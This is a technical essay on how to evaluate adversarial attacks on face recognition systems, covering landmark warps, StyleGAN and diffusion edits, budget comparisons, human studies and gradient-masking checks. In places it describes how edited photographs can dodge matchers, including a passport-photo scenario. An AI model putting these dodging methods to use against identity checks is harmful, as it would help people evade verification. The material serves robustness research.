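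Their experiment can't support that conclusion. GFLM needs class probabilities, so they trained a separate classifier on the people in LFW, attacked that, and passed the warped photographs to the matchers. They never used a matcher's own distance to create the warps. In the same comparison, FGSM used FaceNet's gradients and reached 99.96% on FaceNet but only 35.30% on ArcFace, so an attack can lose most of its success just by being transferred to another matcher. (FGSM also changed the images far more than GFLM did, by the paper's measure of similarity.) A white-box attacker could always submit the same warped photographs, and so achieve at least 23.34% on FaceNet with warps of that size, and possibly much more.

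A proper white-box test would need only a small change to FLM. The signed step works with any loss that has a gradient, so the evaluator can replace $J$ with the distance $D$ between the warped photograph and the reference image:

$$\Delta \leftarrow \Delta + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\Delta D(x^{adv}, x^r)\big)$$

No later paper seems to report a white-box figure of this kind for FLM or GFLM. Deb, Mistry and Parthe (2023) object in *AdvBiom* that geometric warping distorts the face and doesn't guarantee success, but they illustrate the attack with a single example. The warped face's similarity to the original on ArcFace is 0.33, just under their match threshold of 0.36. *AdvFaces* puts ArcFace's threshold at 0.28 for the same false match rate. If both papers used the same version of ArcFace, the warped face would still match at that lower threshold.

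Work on displacement fields has continued, though not specifically on faces. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) computes one field to use on every image, and *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) applies a field to the colour information.

### What alignment can undo

The alignment step in a deployed system removes some geometric changes completely. Deb and colleagues align faces with a similarity transformation, which can rotate, shift and uniformly rescale the image but do nothing else. A standard way to choose it is to bring five points $p_i$ (the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth) as close as possible to their standard positions $q_i$:

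$$\min_{s, R, t} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \| s R\, p_i + t - q_i \|^2$$

Here $R$ is a rotation, $s$ a scale and $t$ a shift. If an attacker rotates the whole photograph by 10 degrees, all five points rotate with it, and the best fit rotates them back. The network receives almost the same crop as before, apart from slight blurring and any corners that the rotation cut off. The same happens with a shift or a uniform zoom.

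A local warp survives alignment because no single rotation, shift and zoom can reverse it. Suppose the nose starts at the centre of the five points, and the attacker moves it 0.05 to the right without moving the eyes or mouth. The average of the five points moves 0.01 to the right, so alignment shifts the whole face 0.01 to the left. The nose ends up 0.04 to the right of its standard position and the other four points 0.01 to the left of theirs, so the nose is still displaced by 0.05 relative to the rest of the face. Similarly, if GFLM widens the nose by 5%, a zoom that restored its width would shrink everything else.

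The 68 landmarks have 136 coordinates, and alignment can cancel only four kinds of joint movement: rotation, scaling, and horizontal and vertical shifts. An attack can still include movements that alignment would cancel. stAdv does not penalise a uniform shift, and GFLM can move all five regions in the same direction. Dabouei and colleagues describe no alignment after the warp, so a full system might have cancelled some of the movement that fooled their classifier. A white-box attacker would avoid this problem by including alignment in the gradient calculation.

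### Redrawing the face with a generative model

BoundStyle, the attack that *StyleAT* introduces, does include it. It uses StyleGAN3, a generative model that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic picture. Small changes to the code can make the person look older, turn the head or alter the lighting.

The attack first looks for the latent code $l$ that reproduces the attacker's photograph. One network supplies a first guess and gradient descent refines it. The attack then fine-tunes the generator $G$ on the result, so that later edits preserve the person's identity better. Finally it searches for a change $\delta$ to the code that makes the edited face as dissimilar as possible to the enrolled photograph $x^r$:

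$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \beta} \; s\big(f(C(G(l + \delta))),\; f(C(x^r))\big)$$

$C$ stands for cropping and alignment, $f$ for the face recognition network and $s$ for similarity. The search works like PGD, with a random start, 30 steps and the length of $\delta$ limited to $\beta$.

DiffPrivate (Le and Carlsson, 2025) instead uses a latent diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise from a compressed representation $z$. It was published as a way for people to protect their photographs from face recognition. The attack changes $z$ so that the decoded face no longer matches. To compare DiffPrivate with BoundStyle, *StyleAT* limits the length of that change, $\|\Delta z\|_2$, to between 1 and 6 and the search to 70 steps.

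### Seven models under increasing budgets

*StyleAT* reports white-box dodging tests from 2026 on seven undefended open-set models: four convolutional networks, the transformer SwinT, and versions of ArcFace and MagFace. The tests used the threshold described earlier, set for a false match rate of 0.01 on LFW. The table gives the average robust accuracy of the seven models, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets.

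| Attack | Budget | LFW | VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.2% (99.1–99.5) | 99.0% (97.4–100) |
| BoundStyle | 1 | 93.1% (90.3–94.9) | 81.3% (75.6–85.3) |
| BoundStyle | 1.5 | 86.0% (83.3–88.9) | 72.6% (67.3–80.8) |
| BoundStyle | 2 | 74.1% (69.4–78.7) | 59.7% (52.6–65.4) |
| BoundStyle | 3 | 45.8% (39.5–52.6) | 37.1% (32.0–45.5) |
| DiffPrivate | 1 | 99.0% (98.6–99.5) | 74.2% (69.0–83.9) |
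| DiffPrivate | 2 | 98.5% (97.7–99.1) | 66.5% (58.7–76.8) |
| DiffPrivate | 3 | 94.6% (89.4–98.6) | 51.3% (44.5–64.5) |
| DiffPrivate | 4 | 73.5% (62.0–85.6) | 31.8% (25.2–41.9) |
| DiffPrivate | 5 | 43.7% (32.9–53.7) | 21.7% (18.1–26.5) |
| DiffPrivate | 6 | 35.4% (28.7–49.1) | 16.3% (14.2–19.4) |

The two budgets are lengths in different latent spaces, so their values can't be compared across attacks. Within each attack, though, the budget clearly matters. BoundStyle lowers the models' performance from the smallest budget onward. On LFW, DiffPrivate has almost no effect at budgets of 1 and 2, then lowers the average from 94.6% to 43.7% between budgets of 3 and 5.

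On VGG-Face, even DiffPrivate's smallest budget makes the models fail on a quarter of their pairs. Those pairs may have been closer to the threshold to begin with, or passing a photograph through the diffusion model may damage it before the attack changes anything. A test with a budget of zero, in which the diffusion model only reconstructs the photograph, would separate the two explanations, but the published tables don't include one. Geometric attacks don't have this problem, because a warp with zero displacement returns the original image.

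None of the seven models came close to withstanding either attack. SwinT had the highest accuracy at the largest budget of both attacks on both datasets. Under BoundStyle on LFW, however, it scored 52.6% to MagFace's 52.2%, and intervals at this budget extend about seven points either way. MobileFace, ArcFace and MagFace, which share a network architecture but were trained differently, scored between 45.0% and 52.2% in the same test.

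At BoundStyle's largest budget on LFW, the percentages no longer fit the stated 216 pairs. The ResNet's 39.52%, for example, matches 83 out of 210, perhaps because the detector found no face in six of the edited images. The figure would be 38.4% if all six counted as successes for the attack and 41.2% if they counted as failures, so leaving them out changes it little.

The number of search steps mattered more. With DiffPrivate at a budget of 5, the ResNet's robust accuracy was 98.2% after 10 steps, 51.9% after 50, 41.7% after 70 and 41.2% after 250. An evaluator who stopped at 10 steps would have concluded that the attack had almost no effect. BoundStyle does much of its damage sooner. At its largest budget, it cut the same model's robust accuracy to 51.2% after three steps, then more slowly to 39.5% after 30 and 38.8% after 50.

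BoundStyle is also faster, at 8.3 seconds per image against 79.1 for DiffPrivate. When *StyleAT* gave both attacks six seconds, the ResNet kept 98.6% under DiffPrivate and 50.9% under BoundStyle's largest budget. Six seconds is about a thirteenth of DiffPrivate's normal running time, so this test is a poor measure of its strength. BoundStyle's 8.3 seconds may exclude the time spent finding latent codes and fine-tuning the generator, which took about nine GPU-days for the 52,269 training pairs, or roughly 15 seconds per pair. If so, attacking a new photograph takes about 23 seconds, and BoundStyle is a little over three times as fast as DiffPrivate, rather than about 9.5 times.

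### How semantic the edits are

Some of DiffPrivate's success comes from pixel noise rather than visible edits. *StyleAT* subtracted the original photographs from the attacked ones and measured how finely the differences varied across the image. BoundStyle's changes had over 90% of their energy within a frequency radius of about 15, while DiffPrivate's extended to about 30, which means finer detail. Filters that mostly remove fine detail, such as JPEG compression, also weaken DiffPrivate much more than BoundStyle. A model could therefore do well against DiffPrivate by resisting noise, without becoming better at recognising an aged or turned face.

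BoundStyle's edits do look semantic, since the main directions in which it changed the latent codes corresponded to ageing, lighting combined with nose shape, younger skin, head pose and face width. But they can also change who the person appears to be. In a study with 181 participants, people recognised about 85% of unedited pairs as the same person, but only 33.2% of pairs with an image edited at BoundStyle's largest budget. All seven models did better than that on LFW. Robust accuracy counts all of these edited pairs as ones that the system should match, even though participants usually did not see the same person.

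## Giving different attacks a comparable budget

Two attacks are comparable only if each is allowed to change the face by the same amount or use the same effort. This is easy for two pixel attacks, since both can have the same limit $\epsilon$. A warp, added noise and an edit by a generative model have no common unit, so most published comparisons put a different limit on each attack, or no limit.

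### What a one-pixel shift costs

Shifting a face image sideways by one pixel can change it more, in Euclidean distance, than adding FGSM noise to the whole image, though few viewers would notice the shift. Suppose a colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, has a vertical edge 50 pixels high where one side of the face meets a dark background, and brightness jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at that edge. A one-pixel shift changes the 150 colour values along the edge by 0.6 each, a Euclidean distance of $0.6\sqrt{150} \approx 7.3$. FGSM with $\epsilon = 8/255$ changes all 37,632 values by 0.031 each, a distance of 6.1. By the norm that records only the largest change, the shift is 19 times as big as the FGSM noise.

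For small displacements, the change at a pixel is roughly the displacement times the local contrast:

$$x(u + \Delta u, v + \Delta v) - x(u, v) \approx \Delta u\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial u} + \Delta v\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial v}$$

A pixel norm therefore measures a large change when an eyebrow moves and almost no change when a smooth cheek stretches, regardless of which alters the face more. Dabouei and colleagues criticise pixel norms on the same grounds for small rotations, shifts and changes of scale. A pixel budget small enough to keep noise faint would rule out most warps, while one large enough to allow them would let a noise attack ruin the image.

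### Counting displacement instead

A warp can naturally be measured by how far the landmarks move, but neither of the landmark attacks by Dabouei and colleagues sets a fixed limit on that distance. FLM only penalises displacement. If every landmark coordinate moves by 0.05, which is 2.8 pixels on a 112-pixel crop, the penalty is $100 \times (0.05^2 + 0.05^2) = 0.5$. The classification loss is the negative logarithm of the correct person's probability, so the movement raises this loss by more than the penalty whenever it cuts the probability by a factor of more than $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, for example from 50% to 30%. FLM can therefore move the landmarks further on a face that is harder to disguise.

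The signed step weakens the penalty further. The penalty has no gradient at zero displacement, so it doesn't affect the first step, and FLM needed only 2.8 steps on average. GFLM drops the penalty. FGSM, which the same paper compares with both, takes one step of fixed size in pixel values. A single success rate for each attack isn't enough to rank the three, because a larger $\epsilon$ for FGSM or slightly fewer steps for GFLM might reverse the order.

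An evaluator could give the warps a real budget by capping the displacement that survives alignment:

$$d = \frac{1}{e}\,\min_{s,R,t}\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\|sR(p_i + \Delta_i) + t - p_i\big\|^2}$$

Here $e$ is the distance between the eyes, which makes $d$ independent of image size, and the minimum removes the effect of shifting, rotating or zooming the whole face. FLM, GFLM and stAdv would be comparable under the same cap on $d$. For stAdv, $d$ can be computed from the displacement field at the landmarks, though this may miss movement between them. But $d$ still treats a three-pixel movement on the jaw the same as one on an eye, and it is zero for attacks that only add noise.

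### Distances from a trained network

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) works for any pair of pictures. It passes both through a network trained on ordinary photographs, takes the features $\phi_l$ at several layers, scales them to length one at each position, and adds up the weighted differences:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l \odot \big(\phi_l(x)_{hw} - \phi_l(x')_{hw}\big)\big\|_2^2$$

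Human judgements of similarity determine the weights $w_l$. Because each feature summarises a patch, a small shift usually increases this distance less than it increases a pixel norm.

Le and Carlsson (2025), in *DiffPrivate*, compared six attacks by LPIPS and by the share of altered photographs that protected the person from models not used to create the attack. On the CelebA-HQ collection and the IRSE50 model, DiffPrivate protected 88.0% with an LPIPS of 0.05. StyleAdv, an older attack built on StyleGAN, protected 41.5% with an LPIPS of 0.14. DiffPrivate did better on both measures, so we can rank it above StyleAdv without a common budget. Fawkes, a privacy tool that adds faint noise, protected 1.5% with an LPIPS of 0.04, but we can't tell from that result alone how it would do at 0.05.

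Fawkes has the lowest LPIPS of the six because its loss function includes LPIPS, as Le and Carlsson point out. They also find its noise visible in their example pictures. An attack that optimises a distance measure can score well on it without looking any better, so a fair comparison needs a measure that none of the attacks optimises. LPIPS also doesn't measure identity specifically, so changing the background may raise it more than changing the nose.

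BoundStyle and DiffPrivate limit their changes with latent-space norms, which are convenient for the attacker but hard for others to interpret. A step of length 1 in StyleGAN3's latent space may age a face or turn it, and these changes may not be equally visible. Latent norms also don't apply to warps or FGSM, whereas people can look at the output of every attack.

### When people no longer see the same person

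The human study in *StyleAT* was such a test. Its participants, a convenience sample, each judged 30 pairs of photographs as "same" or "different". In twenty pairs, both photographs showed the same person, and one was untouched while the other was either untouched or attacked. The other ten pairs showed two different people. Recognition fell from about 85% to 64.8% even at BoundStyle's smallest budget, and to 33.2% at its largest. For DiffPrivate, it fell to 69.8% at a budget of 2 and 47.0% at 6.

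These figures can be used to convert a budget in one latent norm to a comparable budget in the other. The table pairs budgets at which people did about equally well and also lists the average robust accuracy of the seven undefended models.

| Attack and budget | People who saw the same person | Models, LFW | Models, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle, 1 | 64.8% | 93.1% | 81.3% |
| DiffPrivate, 3 | 67.2% | 94.6% | 51.3% |
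| BoundStyle, 1.5 | 57.3% | 86.0% | 72.6% |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 54.9% | 73.5% | 31.8% |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 48.2% | 74.1% | 59.7% |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 47.0% | 35.4% | 16.3% |

The human figures have intervals of about six points either way and combine LFW with VGG-Face, so the matching is rough. Still, at the two higher levels, DiffPrivate reduces the models' recognition far more for the same loss of human recognition. At its largest budget, BoundStyle may look stronger than it is, because much of its effect there comes from edits that also stop people from recognising the face.

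To succeed, such an edit may also need to leave the face recognisable to people. Someone who submits a passport photograph, for example, has to get it past a clerk. If the edited face looks like a stranger's, the clerk may refuse the photograph, and a recognition system that finds no match has arguably given the right answer.

A stricter count credits the attack only where people still see the same person. Let $h_i$ be the share of viewers who do so for pair $i$, and $r_i$ be 1 if the system still matches the pair:

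$$A_{\text{id}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1 - r_i)\,h_i$$

*StyleAT* doesn't publish the human answers pair by pair, but its totals put bounds on $A_{\text{id}}$ if the pictures in the human study were typical of all the pairs tested. Over both datasets, the undefended ResNet failed on about 63% of pairs at BoundStyle's largest budget, which puts $A_{\text{id}}$ between 0% and 33%. At DiffPrivate's largest budget it failed on 73%, which puts $A_{\text{id}}$ between 20% and 47%. So almost every BoundStyle success at that budget may have fooled the viewer too, whereas at least a fifth of DiffPrivate's attempts fooled the model but not the viewer. *StyleAT* treats the largest budgets as stress tests, not as realistic attacks.

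The result of a human check also depends on its design. For *DiffProtect* (2023), another diffusion-based attack, ten online workers rated each of 50 altered photographs from 1 to 10 for how likely it was to show the same person as the original. Both pictures had the same pose, background and clothes, so the workers could match them without recognising the face. An average rating also doesn't show how many viewers would have said "different". The developers then chose a budget that combined a high rating with a 78.4% success rate. That is reasonable for a privacy tool, but it would make the attack look better than it is in a comparison with attacks whose budgets had not been tuned that way.

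### The zero-budget control

A test with a budget of zero, in which the generator only reconstructs the photograph, measures the damage that comes before the attack. With $R_{\text{clean}}$ for accuracy on the originals, $R_0$ for accuracy on the reconstructions and $R_\beta$ for accuracy under attack, the total loss splits in two:

$$R_{\text{clean}} - R_\beta = (R_{\text{clean}} - R_0) + (R_0 - R_\beta)$$

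The first bracket is reconstruction error, and only the second is the work of the attack.

On VGG-Face, DiffPrivate's smallest budget lowers the undefended ResNet's accuracy from 100.0% to 77.4%. On LFW, accuracy stays at 99.1% under the same budget. *StyleAT* doesn't report $R_0$, so we can't tell how much of the 22.6-point drop on VGG-Face is due to the attack. If $R_0$ were 80%, for example, the attack would account for 2.6 of those points.

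The shape of the decline points to reconstruction. On VGG-Face, the ResNet loses 22.6 points with the first unit of DiffPrivate's budget, 9.7 with the second and 16.7 with the third. An attack that gets stronger as its budget grows should not do more damage with the first unit than with the second. BoundStyle does less damage with its first unit than with its second on the same pairs, 16.0 points against 24.4. A fixed loss from passing the photograph through the diffusion model would explain DiffPrivate's early drop, although a group of pairs close to the threshold could also produce one.

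Le and Carlsson report that plain inversion, which runs the diffusion process backwards to find a starting point, gives a reconstruction that differs substantially from the original photograph. They therefore use null-text inversion, which also adjusts the model's empty text prompt at each step to bring the reconstruction closer to the photograph. The control would measure how close it came on VGG-Face.

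The human study has the same gap, because its 85% baseline comes from original photographs. The fall to 64.8% at BoundStyle's smallest budget therefore includes any effect of likeness lost in reconstruction.

A landmark attack with zero displacement returns the original image, but shifting pixels by a fraction of a pixel blurs them through interpolation. A random warp with the same displacement would show how much of the damage comes from blurring and from moving features in any direction. For BoundStyle, a random latent step of length $\beta$ is the equivalent control. If random edits fooled the model almost as often as optimised ones, the success rate would reflect the size of the edit more than the attack.

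An attacker succeeds whenever a photograph no longer matches, whichever bracket the failure came from. The bracket matters to someone who wants to compare attacks or explain why a defence helped.

### Noise inside a semantic edit

The human study contains a hint that DiffPrivate does something viewers can't see. Between budgets of 4 and 5, recognition by people barely changed, from 54.9% to 54.5%, while the models' average accuracy on LFW fell from 73.5% to 43.7%.

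*StyleAT* offers three further pieces of evidence for hidden pixel noise. One is the finer detail in DiffPrivate's changes. This is ambiguous by itself, because the difference between the original and attacked photographs also includes any fine texture the diffusion model failed to reproduce. Subtracting the zero-budget reconstruction from the attacked photograph, instead of subtracting the original, would have removed that texture from the difference.

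The other two are better evidence, because they test whether the fine detail fools the model. Simple filters such as JPEG compression raised accuracy by up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate when the attacker didn't know about them, and by at most 6.0 against BoundStyle. A filter can destroy adversarial noise but can't restore texture that the generator has lost. Adding pixel attacks to the training of a defended ResNet raised its accuracy under DiffPrivate's largest budget from 38.0% to 47.2%, but changed its accuracy under BoundStyle by about one point in either direction.

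*StyleAT* describes the noise as inadvertent, but Le and Carlsson describe it more as a goal. DiffPrivate has two modes, and *StyleAT* apparently tested the one that alters the latent code of Stable Diffusion. For that mode, Le and Carlsson wanted imperceptible perturbations and images with "hidden features that do not match their visual representation".

This complicates the exchange rate in the table above. Matching attacks on human recognition doesn't count invisible noise towards the budget, so it favours any attack that mixes noise into its edits. That is appropriate for measuring how easily a photograph that still looks like its owner can escape a match. But for measuring whether a model copes with ageing or a turned head, DiffPrivate's figures make the model look worse than it is. An evaluator could estimate the effect of the visible edits by blurring the difference between the attacked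 image and the reconstruction, adding the blurred difference back to the reconstruction and testing the result.

### Equal time

*StyleAT* reports a six-second test that left the ResNet at 98.6% under DiffPrivate and 50.9% under BoundStyle. DiffPrivate had no cap on its latent change in this test, so the time limit was its only constraint.

The 50.9% accuracy reported for BoundStyle at six seconds is puzzling. According to the paper, six seconds allow about 30 steps, but its table of step counts gives 39.5% after 30 steps and 51.2% after three, so 50.9% fits three to five steps. Perhaps some fixed overhead used up part of the time. Correcting this would only widen BoundStyle's lead at six seconds.

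A single time limit has the same weakness as a single distortion budget. If time is proportional to steps, DiffPrivate at a budget of 5 leaves 98.2% after about 11 seconds, 51.9% after 57 and 41.7% after 79. BoundStyle at its largest budget reaches 51.2% in under a second and 39.5% in 8.3 seconds. BoundStyle is therefore far ahead for most of the first minute, before DiffPrivate nearly catches up. However, 54.5% of viewers still see the same person in DiffPrivate's edits, compared with 33.2% for BoundStyle's. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) plots accuracy against computation for pixel attacks, and the same plot would have been more informative here than one row at six seconds.

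Timing also has to start at the same point for both attacks. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) includes a rival attack's null-text inversion in that attack's time per image, because the inversion has to come first. By that rule, BoundStyle's time would be closer to 23 seconds than 8.3.

How much an attack's running time matters depends on what the attack is for. Adversarial training needs tens of thousands of attacked images, so a ninefold difference in speed determines which attack is usable. Someone preparing one passport photograph can leave a computer running overnight, so the way to judge their chances is by the face recognition model's remaining accuracy after a long search.

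### Equal passes through the model

Running time depends on hardware and on how well the code is written, so *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) counts passes through the target model. Each attack may use at most 2,000 passes per image, forward and backward in total, which allows 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. The benchmark keeps the best adversarial image each attack finds, whereas many attack programs return the last one. It also records the whole curve of robust accuracy against the perturbation budget.

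It then combines all the attacks by taking the smallest successful perturbation for each image. With $\rho$ for clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ for the budget at which this combined attack brings accuracy to zero, and $U_a$ and $U_*$ for the areas up to $\varepsilon_0$ under the curves of attack $a$ and of the combination, the score is

$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - U_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - U_*}$$

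Suppose a model starts at 100% and the combined attack lowers it linearly to zero at a budget of 4. Then $\rho\varepsilon_0$ is 4 and $U_*$ is 2. An attack with an area of 2.5 scores $(4 - 2.5)/(4 - 2) = 0.75$. An attack that never succeeds within the range scores 0.

Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on classifiers of objects and animals, and found that two implementations of the same attack can differ more than two different attacks do. In one set of tests on small photographs, APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in a popular library. The library's version started from five random points instead of one and used up its passes too early. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that comparisons without a common cap instead favour attacks with many restarts or internal searches,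 because these get more computation than the others.

The benchmark covers only attacks limited by pixel norms, and none of its tests use faces. Its method would suit FLM, GFLM and stAdv with little change. The cap on passes would stay the same, and the displacement $d$ would replace the pixel norm. FLM's speed would then matter less than how far it has to move the face, and stAdv, which uses its extra time to search for a smooth field, might perform better.

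The cap on passes would hardly limit BoundStyle and DiffPrivate. Their usual 30 and 70 steps use about 60 and 140 passes through the recognition network, and most of their computation is probably in the generators, which the benchmark doesn't count. At the full 2,000 passes, BoundStyle would take about five minutes per image and DiffPrivate about 19. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which compares attacks on language models, counts arithmetic operations in every model an attack uses. Doing the same here would measure a diffusion model's denoising steps and gradients through the face recogniser in the same unit. This would equalise only computation, so the comparison would still need the human check of whose face the final image shows.

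## Telling a strong defence from a failed attack

An attack with a fair budget and plenty of time can still miss images that would have fooled the system, so its measured success rate is only a lower bound on what the best possible attack within the same budget would achieve. Formal verification could rule out a better attack by proving that no image within the budget works, but Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, note that verification tends to return "unknown" or fail on networks as large as current face models. Evaluators therefore have to look for signs that the attack went wrong.

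### Gradients that lead nowhere

Suppose an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph and can set its strength $t$ anywhere from 0 to 8 brightness levels. The photograph's similarity to the passport picture is $s = 0.70 - 0.06t$, and the gate's threshold is 0.30. The gradient is −0.06 everywhere, so PGD raises the strength to 8, where the similarity is 0.22 and the gate no longer accepts the match.

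A defence now rounds the pixel values before recognition. Strengths below 2 vanish, strengths from 2 up to 6 all act like 4, and strengths of 6 or more act like 8:

| Strength of the pattern | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, undefended | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Similarity, with rounding | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The similarity is constant between the jumps, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at its starting point. The evaluator records a failed attack, but the pattern still works at strength 8. It now also works at strength 6, where the undefended gate would have matched the faces. The defence has therefore raised the measured robust accuracy while making the system slightly easier to fool.

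Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients fail to lead an attack to adversarial images that still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one year of a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the budgets set by the defences' developers. The tests used digits and photographs of objects, not faces, but the causes of gradient masking are general.

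One cause is a step with no useful derivative, such as the rounding above. The attacker can work around this by ignoring the step when computing the gradient, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation.

A flat loss has the same effect. Suppose a system converts the similarity $s$ into a confidence, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-100(s - 0.30)})$, and declares a match when $p$ exceeds 0.5, which is equivalent to $s$ exceeding 0.30. At a similarity of 0.70, $p$ is within about $4 \times 10^{-18}$ of 1, so 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1 and the computed gradient is zero. An attack that uses the gradient of $p$ therefore fails, even though attacking $s$ directly works on the same system.

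Embedding models also have a flat spot of their own. With $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of the embedding, the gradient of the distance is

$$\nabla_x D(x, x^r) = 2J^\top\big(f(x) - f(x^r)\big)$$

If the evaluator uses the same file as the starting photograph and the reference, the bracket is zero, so a dodging attack has no direction to follow and FGSM would fail on every face. The version of BoundStyle that *StyleAT* uses in training also compares each edited face with its own original, but it avoids this problem by starting from a random edit.

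Randomness in a defence can also hide the right direction from an attack. Suppose the true gradient is −0.06, but a random resizing step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.20 to each measurement. A single measurement has the wrong sign 38% of the time, so many of the signed steps cancel out. The attack can instead average over the defence's random choices, which is known as expectation over transformation. An average of 100 measurements has the wrong sign about 0.1% of the time. Athalye and colleagues broke a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. The defence's developers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues' attack summed the gradients from ten random draws at every step and reduced accuracy to 0%.

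### Checks on the search

Adding steps to an attack should eventually stop improving it. DiffPrivate passes this check on the undefended ResNet in *StyleAT*, where robust accuracy was the same after 250 steps as after 100. But a plateau alone doesn't show that the attack worked, because a search with a zero gradient plateaus immediately. On the rounded photograph, for example, a thousand steps of PGD achieve no more than a single step does.

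Random restarts catch some of these cases. A random starting strength on the rounded photograph lands at 6 or above a quarter of the time, and the attack then succeeds without any gradient. If each start independently has a one-in-five chance of succeeding on any image, measured robust accuracy is 80% with one start and 11% with ten. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks for 100 to 10,000 steps, as needed, and argue that a defence which only makes the attack ten times slower has not made the model more robust.

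An attack with no limit on how much it changes the image should always succeed, because the attacker can submit any picture, such as the victim's own photograph for impersonation or a random stranger's for dodging. At a false match rate of 0.01, the stranger's photograph avoids a match 99% of the time without any search. If an unlimited dodging attack succeeds less often than that, its search has failed. DiffPrivate failed this way in the six-second test in *StyleAT*, which had no cap on the edits and no defence to explain the failure. GFLM has no limit on displacement either, so the same check applies to its results against defended models.

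An attack that takes many small steps, such as PGD or BIM, should do at least as well as FGSM, which takes a single large one. If FGSM beats PGD at the same perturbation budget, PGD has probably got stuck near its starting point. When Yang and colleagues attacked a ResNet50, BIM fooled it with a smaller change than FGSM needed, as expected.

Random sampling should find nothing that the gradient attack missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If any of them works where the gradient attack failed, the gradients are misleading. Finding none is only weak evidence that the defence is strong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. The check is more powerful for warps than for pixel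 noise, because GFLM varies at most 20 numbers (a scale and a shift in each direction for each of five regions), and 100,000 samples cover those options far better than they cover the 37,632 values of a crop.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turned checks like these into six automatic tests. One looks for "silent success", in which the attack finds an image that fools the model but returns a later one that doesn't. This bug in the attack code makes the defence look stronger than it is.

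### Comparing white-box with transferred attacks

A white-box attack should succeed at least as often as images transferred from another model, since a white-box attacker could submit those same images. Athalye and colleagues applied this check to thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding seemed to keep 80% accuracy on small photographs of objects under a white-box attack. But in the defence's own evaluation, transferred images had lowered accuracy to 67%, so the white-box attack was too weak to support the 80% figure. An attack designed for the encoding cut accuracy to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone.

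The same check applies to the face classifiers of Tong and colleagues. The table shows how often PGD dodging attacks on 100 photographs succeeded, grouped by what the attacker knew. The number after each ArcFace model's name shows how many layers it has.

| Target | Nothing | Training data | Architecture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 40% | 51% | 93% | 94% |
| FaceNet | 83% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
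| ArcFace18 | 87% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| ArcFace50 | 87% | 90% | 81% | 99% |
| ArcFace101 | 81% | 78% | 86% | 96% |

Attacks with full knowledge have the highest success rate, or tie for it, in every row. The same is true for the attacks that draw glasses, stickers or masks on the face, and for all the impersonation tests, making 40 comparisons in total. The white-box attacks therefore pass this check, although on VGGFace the margin is only one photograph.

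However, totals can hide a failed attack. PGD with full knowledge failed on six VGGFace photographs, and the attacker who knew only the architecture failed on seven. If the two sets of failures don't overlap, the transferred images fooled the model on all six photographs where the white-box search found nothing. Comparing outcomes image by image would show whether they overlap.

The transferred attack also has to be strong, or the check is too easy to pass. Tong and colleagues attacked ArcFace50 knowing only its training data. PGD on a single substitute model succeeded on 35% of the photographs. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, raised this to 55%, and using four substitute models as well raised it to 90%. Suppose a new defence cut white-box success to 60%. If the 90% attack still worked as well, it would show that the white-box search was failing. The 35%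 attack would not reveal this, because its success rate is below 60%.

Some attacks transfer so badly that the check can rarely detect a failed white-box attack. Stickers fooled ArcFace50 94% of the time with full knowledge of the model but at most 14% of the time with less, so a broken white-box sticker attack with 20% success would pass because 20% is above 14%. Among semantic attacks, the check is more useful for BoundStyle than for DiffPrivate, because on LFW BoundStyle's transferred success was on average 76% of its white-box success, against 43% for DiffPrivate.

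### What AutoAttack assumes

An evaluator who tunes an attack by hand may stop too early, especially if the defence is their own. To prevent this, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of APGD with different losses. FAB searches for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack alters random squares of pixels and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients. Croce and Hein applied it to more than 50 published models, and in all but one case it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported.

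One of the APGD losses avoids a common cause of flat gradients. With $y$ for the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest scores, it is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

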